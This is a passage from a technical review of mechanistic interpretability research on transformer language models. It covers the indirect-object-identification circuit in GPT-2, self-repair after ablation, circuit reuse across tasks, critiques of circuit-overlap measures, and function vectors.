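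Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a version of activation patching restricted to a single route. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let it reach only a chosen set of readers, such as the name movers' queries, while every other head kept its original output. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. They left the MLPs in place throughout, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' part of the computation.

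### Cutting the circuit in two

The name movers' queries are a natural place to cut this circuit. The part before them determines which name to avoid, and the rest copies a name to the output. The S-inhibition heads' output at the word "to" connects the two parts. If this output is a good interface, an experimenter should be able to insert the signal from a different sentence and predict the model's answer.

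Wang and colleagues suspected that the signal carries both the repeated name (the token signal) and the place where that name first appeared (the position signal). To separate the two, they recorded the S-inhibition heads' outputs on altered sentences. Replacing every name with a random one keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the first two names, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary", keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. Making Mary the giver inverts both. They then patched the recorded outputs into the original sentences and measured the logit difference.

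| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum roughly reproduces these results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference. The coefficients summarise the same six results, so this isn't a true prediction. It does show that the two signals nearly add, when they could have interacted in a more complicated way.

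This is good evidence for composability. Wang and colleagues measured both the logits and the name movers' attention, which shifted to the first "John" when the patch inverted both signals. The random-name row is especially informative because the signal there comes from a sentence about different people, yet 69% of the logit difference remains. The position signal also seems to be relative, since lengthening the beginning of the sentence while keeping the two occurrences of "John" the same distance apart left the logit difference at 3.57. The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on something like a pointer to the name that the name movers should avoid.

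Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to construct sentences that should confuse the model. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, "Mary had a good day", and then John gives away a bottle of milk. Both names appear twice, so the early heads should mark both. GPT-2 small preferred "John" as the recipient in 23% of such sentences, but in only 0.4% when the middle sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and they did not trace how the model processes them.

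### Two ways to compute the position signal

Duplicate-token heads and induction heads find the earlier "John" by different routes, and both could supply its position. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of both groups at once, using sentences with altered positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The position signal therefore comes almost entirely from these two groups. The token signal must take another route, probably straight from the second "John", to which the S-inhibition heads attend.

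This looks like equivalent supply, since two different computations provide the same fact to the same readers. But the experiment doesn't establish that, because it patched both groups of heads together. Both groups are also active on the same sentences, so their outputs normally add up and neither has to replace the other. To test equivalence, an experimenter would have to remove the induction heads' contribution, strengthen the duplicate-token heads' contribution to match, and check whether the S-inhibition heads still write the same output.

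### Finding the channel in the weights

Path patching shows which heads affect one another but not which directions in the residual stream they use. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these directions in the weights of GPT-2 small. They began with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly one weight matrix feeds into another:

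CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. W₁ is the earlier head's output-value matrix, which turns the information at the attended position into what the head writes. W₂ is the later head's query-key matrix for Q- and K-composition, and its output-value matrix for V-composition. The query-key matrix determines where the later head attends. The score is high if the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes.

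In GPT-2 small the score was too noisy to use. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

W = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction u is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of the direction v, with s setting the strength. The matrix has 768 rows and columns, but a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 internal dimensions, so 64 pieces are enough. In the paper's notation, 8.6.2 is piece 2 of head 8.6.

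A little algebra shows why splitting helps. The u vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the score of the whole head is a weighted average of the scores of its pieces:

CS(whole head)² = Σ sᵢ² CS(piece i)² / Σ sᵢ²

Suppose all 64 pieces are equally strong, 63 of them score 0.04 and one scores 0.20. The whole head then scores about 0.047, only slightly above 0.04, even though one piece scores five times as much as the others.

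When Merullo and colleagues scored the pieces separately, the known connections stood out. Piece 8.6.2's composition score with the queries of name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average, far higher than the scores of head 8.6's other pieces. The other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant piece, so each seems to write to 9.9 along one direction. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds into the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two pieces, which makes that channel two-dimensional.

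The method failed for K-composition. Previous-token head 4.11 writes a record that induction head 5.5 uses in its keys, but none of head 4.11's pieces stood out. Merullo and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the record has to identify the previous token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, which would need many directions, whereas the S-inhibition signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second. If so, the method detects connections that use few directions but can miss those that use many, and two heads may be connected even when no piece stands out. The scores for queries and keys are also hard to calculate in models with rotary position embeddings, which put a position-dependent step between the two.

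You can't tell from a high score what a channel carries either. Of all the heads before 9.9, 8.3 had the highest-scoring piece, but it is not an S-inhibition head. It seems to attend to words that would be plausible continuations. In "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gives "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% when the verb doesn't fit. Removing its strongest piece changed the inhibition of names by less than 0.01. Several heads therefore contribute to the name mover's queries, and some of them contribute different information.

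### Editing the signal

To check that the channels affect behaviour, Merullo and colleagues deleted single pieces from the weights and measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring piece of one S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, although head 7.3 made little difference. Keeping only the highest-scoring piece in each head lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only each head's largest piece, the one with the highest s, lowered it to 0.04. The composition score picks out the relevant pieces, but more than half of the inhibition depends on something outside them.

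Next, they replaced an S-inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the direction v from its main piece. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with it second. By changing the multiplier, they could make name mover 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The direction came from the weights alone, so the inserted vector contained nothing about the names in the sentence. Random heads and unrelated pieces did not have this effect. Adding vectors from head 3.0's two-dimensional channel at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which name 9.9 avoided, so the name mover can be controlled from either interface.

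The effect on the model's answer was weaker than the effect on attention. When Merullo and colleagues patched the one-dimensional channels between pairs of nearly identical sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. Patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this purpose lowered the logit difference by 111.5% and switched the name in 45.1% of cases. Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal in the S-inhibition heads' full outputs, which lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a fall of 128%. The comparison is rough because the sentences differed, but it suggests that the narrow channels carry most, though not all, of the position signal.

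One number per head is enough to choose between two names. To test more candidates, Merullo and colleagues designed a "laundry list" task. The first sentence lists objects to buy, the second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. With three or more objects, scaling a single S-inhibition piece moved head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. When they varied the main pieces of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, the three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each place in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and broke up.

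They then set the signal to the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model gets with four. This is evidence of reuse, because it shows that the same channel controls which item the model retrieves in a second task. It isn't a way to make GPT-2 better at lists, since the experimenters needed the correct answer to choose the region. On web text, the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and".

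The laundry list task also changes how we should understand the four S-inhibition heads. IOI sentences have only two names, so an experimenter can make name mover 9.9 favor either one by using a single S-inhibition head, and the heads look interchangeable. With longer lists, no single head is enough, and the three that Merullo and colleagues varied seem to supply different coordinates of one position. Several heads write the signal and several name movers read it, but the evidence doesn't show that one head's contribution could replace another's, because Merullo and colleagues set the signals by hand rather than swapping two heads' natural outputs.

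### Heads that take over from the name movers

Wang and colleagues found another kind of redundancy when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they knocked out the three they had already found, all at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They did this by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, which removes the particular name but keeps the general information that a name comes next.

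They repeated the path patching after the knockout and found eight other heads that now affected the answer, which they called backup name movers. Four of these (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like the original name movers. The others are a mixed group, including two that copy both names and one that mostly copies "John". Some of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which lowered the logit of "Mary" less than before. One of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

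Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, write exactly the same vectors after the knockout as before it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 changes nothing that layer 9 receives. Only the later processing of what 9.0 and 9.7 write can change. Wang and colleagues also report that the main contributors after the knockout were already contributing slightly before it. Some of the backup heads were therefore always supplying part of the answer, although the word "backup" suggests that they do nothing until the name movers fail.

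Wang and colleagues guessed that this redundancy came from training with dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

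To see how the rest of the model responded, they tracked each layer's direct effect, the amount its output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the top answer, but lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

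### Recovery without a second supplier

Only the increase in layer 20 suggests that a second component supplies the signal. When a late MLP merely stops lowering the answer's logit, nothing has replaced the missing signal, although the usual measurement gives the same number. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. The model appears to have recovered 1.4, but this could happen either because another component added 1.4 or because a late MLP subtracted 1.4 less.

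| | Removed head | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later component takes over: before removal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Later component takes over: after removal | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Later component suppresses the answer: before removal | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Later component suppresses the answer: after removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the suppressing network, nothing is left to support the answer after the removal. McGrath and colleagues found that the balance between the two responses changes with depth. Attention layers accounted for much more of the compensation after early ablations, but by layer 22 the MLPs predicted it better. At layer 23, where compensation was most closely related to the size of the loss, almost all of it came from MLPs that had stopped suppressing the answer. The strongest statistical evidence for self-repair in this model is therefore poor evidence that other components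 supply an equivalent signal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, they replaced one head's output at a time over a million tokens of its training data. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

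If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the right answer scored higher without the head. Dedicated spare heads should behave more consistently than this.

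Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in Pythia's last layer. In these models a layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last attention layer, and only the final layer normalisation can respond. It divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

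change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, without any component changing what it writes.

Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens for which one last-layer head of a smaller Pythia model mattered most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They estimate that layer normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair. This effect should matter less in IOI, because Wang and colleagues measured the difference between two logits, and increasing a difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07.

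Suppression is probably more important there. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that partly explains the IOI backups as a by-product of copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word the model is already about to repeat. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", a copy-suppressing head has less to suppress. This fits the weakening of the negative name movers, but it can't fully explain the backups, because heads such as 10.10 do copy "Mary" to the output. IOI therefore seems to have some real backup heads, though the 5% figure doesn't measure how much of the recovery they provide.

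Even when a second component does replace a missing one, it may match the original only in its effect on the output. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of two names, and McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the top answer. Neither group checked whether the replacement also restored what other components would have read from the missing one. McGrath and colleagues note that a compensating layer might replace the missing features or only their effect on the logits, and that further ablations would be needed to tell which.

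### A search that found almost no backup

Some circuits may lack this kind of redundancy. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for backups in circuits that distinguish animate from inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with something like a storm. They measured the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

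They ranked the connections in four models using an automated method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, then kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. They then removed this circuit and searched again in what was left. In a second version, they removed only the 20 most important connections.

| Model | Original circuit | Best circuit after removing all of it | Best circuit after removing its top 20 connections |
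|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.2% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.1% | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.9% | 0.007% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6% | 0.003% | 1.6% |

(Each figure is the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the difference that it restores.)

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the original circuits are not just one choice among many equally good ones. They caution that the test doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might involve far more connections, or might appear only with different data or a different measure of success. Search methods can also find several circuits for one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found several for copying sequences.

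A backup would also have to compensate for more in this test than in the IOI knockout. Wang and colleagues removed three heads near the end of their circuit and left the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads in place, so other heads could still use the same signal. Punzo and colleagues removed connections from every stage. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in their circuits, so even the top 20 connections very probably include it. If most of the information about the verb enters through that connection, removing it would leave a backup in a late layer with little of that information to use.

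The replacement values matter too. When Punzo and colleagues ablated the top 20 connections in each of the four full models, faithfulness fell below 10%. But they replaced the activations with those from the opposite prompt, so the connections for "inspected" now carried information about "flooded". A backup would have had to overcome this false signal, whereas the backups in IOI only had to make up for a missing one. The animacy results are good evidence against a second compact route from the verb to the answer, but they don't show whether other components could take over a single late step.

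## Shared heads in a second GPT-2 task: coloured objects

Wang and colleagues inferred what the name movers and S-inhibition heads do from one kind of sentence, so the names may not describe what these heads do more generally. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in a task without people or indirect objects.

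### Which colour is the pencil?

A typical prompt describes a table with a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks "What color is the pencil?" A worked example with its answer comes first, so that the model replies with a colour. GPT-2 small did badly, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. On 1,000 prompts it always replied with one of the three colours on the table, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. A random choice would be right 33% of the time, and on IOI the model ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

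They traced both tasks in GPT-2 medium with path patching, the method Wang and colleagues had used, and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. For coloured objects, the patched outputs came from a prompt that was identical except for the object named in the question.

| Step | IOI | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Mostly the same heads detect the repeated object |
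| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4, 13.13) signal which name to avoid | Content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7, 12.15) signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads (such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5) copy a name | Mostly the same heads copy a colour |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 lowers the repeated name | 19.1 has little effect |

The two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appear only in the coloured-objects circuit. Since 25 + 4 + 3 = 32, the 78% is an intersection over union.

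The content gatherers are new, so Merullo and colleagues tested them separately. When they blocked these heads' attention from the last token to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance. Blocking three other heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at 49.9%. Nearly all the information about which object the question concerns must therefore pass through the content gatherers.

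The case for reuse is strongest at the copying step, where the same heads behave the same way in both tasks. The more a mover head attends to a colour, the more it raises that colour's logit, just as it does with names in IOI. But the heads' importance differs between the tasks. Head 18.5 matters more in IOI, while head 15.14 accounts for 28% of the logit difference in coloured objects.

The 78% overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of this size, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads. A fairer comparison is with the circuits for unrelated tasks, because some heads may be useful for almost everything. Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two such tasks: giving a plausible end year for an event that began in a year such as 1732, and naming a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the year circuit, four also appear in the coloured-objects circuit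 and three in the IOI circuit. Of the 16 in the capitals circuit, four appear in both. As an intersection over union, each of these overlaps would be about 10% or less. This makes the 78% fairly convincing, although the comparison includes only two other tasks, and the researchers picked coloured objects because it seemed to need a strategy like the one in IOI.

The capitals circuit shares four heads with the other two circuits, and all four are mover heads. In the capitals task, they attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris", so "copying" is too narrow a term for what they do. Early MLPs have already added information to the residual stream at "France", and the mover heads move some of it to the last position.

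The overlap shrinks in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But Merullo and colleagues found that four of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads still act as mover heads on coloured objects, and one acts as a negative mover, though none of them ranks in the top ten for that task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same method without sharing their most important heads.

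### Repairing the coloured-objects circuit

The inhibition heads were active on coloured objects, but they spread their attention over all three colours on the table and the answer to the worked example. They slightly reduced the model's performance, since patching their outputs improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover gave most of its attention to the first token, which often means that a head is doing nothing.

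Merullo and colleagues tested what would happen if these four heads behaved as they do in IOI. At the last token, they forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change to all four heads introduced no new mistakes. It isn't a practical way to improve GPT-2, because the experimenter has to know which colours are wrong. This also makes the rise in accuracy less impressive than it looks, since the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and making it attend to the wrong answers was bound to help.

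The inhibition heads are more informative because they act mainly through other heads. If they work as they do in IOI, changing them should turn the mover heads away from the wrong colours, and it did. The mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues measured these changes only on the 496 prompts that the model already got right, so the changes don't merely reflect mistakes turning into correct answers. Across all the heads they had not intervened on, those with the largest effect on the logits beforehand also tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69).

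The repair is stronger evidence than the overlap, which doesn't show what a shared head passes on. Knowledge of a connection in one task correctly predicted the effect of activating it in another. This supports composability as well as reuse, in a task where the model makes no good use of the connection on its own.

The experiment doesn't establish that the signal was the same in both tasks. In IOI, the inhibition heads read a mark left by the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". The wrong colours need not appear twice, so there may be no such mark in the coloured-objects task. The inhibition heads presumably wrote something about the colour's identity or position instead, and the mover heads responded to it. One could test whether the two signals are equivalent by recording the inhibition heads' outputs on IOI sentences and inserting them into coloured-objects prompts.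 If they are, outputs from sentences that repeat the first name should steer the mover heads away from the first colour, and likewise for the second name and colour.

The content gatherers and the inhibition heads also both affect the mover heads' queries. They aren't substitutes, however, because content gatherers direct the mover heads' attention towards certain tokens, while inhibition heads direct it away from others.

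Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 medium doesn't use its inhibition heads properly because the information they need arrives too late. The content gatherers sit in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the model has finished identifying the object the question is about. Unlike a function in a program, which can be called whenever its input is ready, a head runs once per token, at a fixed depth. A transformer can therefore contain two compatible parts but be unable to join them because they come in the wrong order.

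### When overlap is misleading

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* criticises inferring a shared algorithm from overlapping circuits, and cites the 78% figure as an example. To separate components that reflect a shared step from those that nearly every task needs, the paper compares circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks include addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, the paper takes the top 10% of components by estimated importance. A task's circuit consists of the components that are in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

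The paper then tests two properties. A circuit is consistent if it covers most of what each example uses. It is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does:

specificity gap for task A = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

| Circuit made of | Importance estimated by | Share of an example's circuit covered (median) | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
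|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

EAP-IG and RelP are both fast approximations of activation patching. They give the same contrast between components and neurons, but often identify different components as important. For a single task, the circuits from the two methods have an average intersection over union (IoU, or Jaccard index) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an IoU of 0.56. Changing the method therefore alters the circuit more than changing the task does. An overlap figure from a single method may reflect that method's tendency to select certain components regardless of the task.

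MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits EAP-IG finds in the two Gemma models. Each model has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of components is about 24. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, an IoU of 0.85, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

The same preference makes the specificity gap harder to interpret. In each of the five models, the EAP-IG circuit for an addition example includes over 90% of the MLP blocks on average. Setting that many blocks to zero should ruin performance on almost any task, and no gap can appear once accuracy is as low as it can go. Under RelP, which selects fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, the gap rose to about 13 points in both Gemma models but stayed near zero in the other three. The evidence is therefore good that these circuits are too coarse to isolate a task, but weaker that the tasks have no separate mechanisms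 at the level of components.

This undermines the coloured-objects result less than one might expect from the headline numbers, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, which leaves out the main source of the inflated overlap, and they found little overlap with their two unrelated tasks. But they didn't check whether removing the 25 shared heads would leave performance on unrelated tasks intact, as it should if the heads form a module for choosing among alternatives in the text.

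Some shared heads are general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 14 MLP blocks and three heads common to all six tasks. One of the heads attends mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another, head 18 in layer 15, gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI sentences. This head might have a broad, reusable function, such as fetching the tokens that matter, but attention alone can't show what it does with them.

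Dividing the model into smaller parts creates a different problem. Removing the neuron-level circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on the task at all. The paper found a similar result in Gemma-2-2B, where removing the 256 sparse dictionary features that recur across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. The recurring features probably represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. A list of recurring parts can therefore miss an operation that recurs but works on different content each time.

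Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also found that circuits can share function even when they overlap little. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and half tested its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for the form tasks had little overlap with one another, but each performed the other form tasks better than the use tasks.

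A more direct way to test reuse is to choose the heads on one task and keep them fixed for the next. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this in Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They varied how often the letters B and C occurred in a long string and selected eight heads that carried the effect of these counts on the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then gave the model 16 short reports in ordinary English, some supporting one state of affairs and some another, and asked which state had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

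So these heads matter for both kinds of counting, although an ablation doesn't show whether they pass on the same information in each. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because heads chosen for one ordering of the letters sometimes failed when the same letters were reordered. When Li and colleagues tested eight such heads on another ordering, their score ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84. A score of 1 means that patching the heads' average outputs fully reproduces the effect of the counts, and a negative score means that patching does worse than leaving the model unchanged.

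### One head, two instructions

A head could also matter in two tasks but behave differently in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by keeping the heads and the facts fixed and changing only the instruction. Each prompt lists which of three arrows, A → B, B → C and A → C, are present in a small graph. One instruction asks whether A → B and B → C are both present, which would make a path from A to C. The other asks about the direct arrow from A to C.

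In each of five models, they chose three heads at increasing depth, H1 to H3. They pushed a head's output a distance δ in each direction along a fixed line and measured the effect on a later site:

influence = (later activation after the positive push − later activation after the negative push) / 2δ

Both activations are measured in standard deviations along a fixed direction, and δ is two standard deviations. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the influence of H1 on H3 was 0.0107 when the question was about the path and 0.0238 when it was about the direct arrow. The second value is more than double the first, but it still means that moving H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

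A second experiment, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, produced much larger changes. Each prompt instructed the model to read either fact 1 or fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett measured the average difference in activations between the two instructions and added it to the residual stream before layer 12 in prompts whose written instruction was to read fact 1. They also tried the reverse. Both models switched to the other fact in all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer.

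The heads switched too. Mohapatra and Bassett measured the mean squared change in a head's output when a fact changed from absent to present.

| Head in Gemma | Response to fact 1, before → after the edit | Response to fact 2, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| H3 | 16.4 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 16.7 |

These numbers are nearly mirror images, which suggests that the heads may have one role throughout rather than two separate ones. They may carry information about whichever fact the model has been asked to read, like one function called with different arguments. The mover heads are similar, since they copy a name in one task and a colour in the other. A head can therefore change what it responds to and still be a module, provided that we can identify what determines the change.

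It is a bigger problem for composability if the same output has different effects in different tasks. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated two linear maps from changes in H2 to changes in H3, one with the edit and one without. They then used the maps to predict how H3 would respond when H2's output changed for another reason. In Gemma, the map for the matching condition had a 53.6% lower squared error than the average of the two maps, so the connection between the heads depends on the task. In Qwen, the error was only 5.0% lower, which could mean that the connection is nearly the same in both conditions or that neither map predicts well.

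In a further test, they fine-tuned both models on graph questions and asked whether two arrows were both present. They applied the same push to H2 with the other arrow present, when the arrow under test could decide the answer, and with it absent, when the arrow under test could not. H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in the first context for Gemma and 1.53 times as large for Qwen, or about 18% and 24% larger in terms of distance. Someone who had studied this connection in one context could therefore predict its response in the other only roughly.

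H2 and H3 aren't bottlenecks. With the edit still in place, restoring either head alone to its unedited output reversed only 0.6–1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Most heads in the later layers had also switched to the other fact. The results show how a typical late head changes with the task, but they don't establish that H2 and H3 form a circuit the model relies on.

### When a shared head counts as a module

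Finding a head in two circuits isn't enough to show that it is a reusable module. The researcher should select the head on one task, test it on another and check that removing it does much less damage to tasks that shouldn't need it. A single description of what the head does should predict its output in both tasks, including any change in what it responds to. "Carries whatever it attends to" covers both names and colours, but "important for the answer" is too vague because it would cover almost anything. Finally, the same change in the head's output should have the same effect on later components in both tasks, or an effect the researcher can predict from the context.

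GPT-2 medium's mover heads nearly meet these conditions. The same description fits them in both tasks, and they respond as expected to a change in the inhibition heads, although nobody has tested how much unrelated tasks depend on them. The inhibition heads meet the conditions less well. They can steer the mover heads in both tasks, but on coloured objects this helps only when an experimenter chooses where the inhibition heads attend.

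## Instructions and examples as two sources of one task signal

To get the opposite of "push" from a language model, a user can write "The antonym of push is", or list a few pairs of opposites followed by "push:". The first prompt names the task, while the second requires the model to infer it from the pairs. If both prompts lead to the same intermediate signal, later layers could carry out the task regardless of how the model identified it. This would be a more abstract case of equivalent supply than the earlier ones, because the signal would specify an operation rather than the colour of a disc or the position of a name.

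### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a signal of this kind in prompts with examples. They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 attention heads each.

For the antonym task, they ran the model on prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, old: new, big:" and recorded every attention head's output at the last token. They then averaged each head's output over many antonym prompts that the model answered correctly. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average should keep what the prompts share and lose most of what is specific to any one answer.

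To find the heads that matter, they shuffled the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: new, old: cold, big:", which removes the rule. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its antonym average and measured

effect of the head = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

Suppose the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement. The head's effect is then 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over all their tasks and kept the ten heads with the highest scores, out of 448. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of their averages:

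v = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀

Here a₁ is the first head's average output on antonym prompts, a₂ is the second head's, and so on. The function vector for another task uses the same ten heads, with their outputs averaged over that task's prompts instead.

They then added v to the residual stream after layer 9, about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a prompt without examples, such as "big:". Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. The test included only questions that GPT-J answers correctly given ten examples, so the vector recovers a little over half of the accuracy that the examples provide.

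The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word for x, GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens in 0.3% of cases. Adding the vector raised this to 67.7%. Function vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the vectors trigger computation in later layers rather than supply the answer directly.

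The tokens that the vector decodes to only partly show how it affects later layers. Applying the unembedding to the antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy" as the most likely tokens. Todd and colleagues constructed a second vector that matched the first on its 100 most likely tokens, but it reached 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original.

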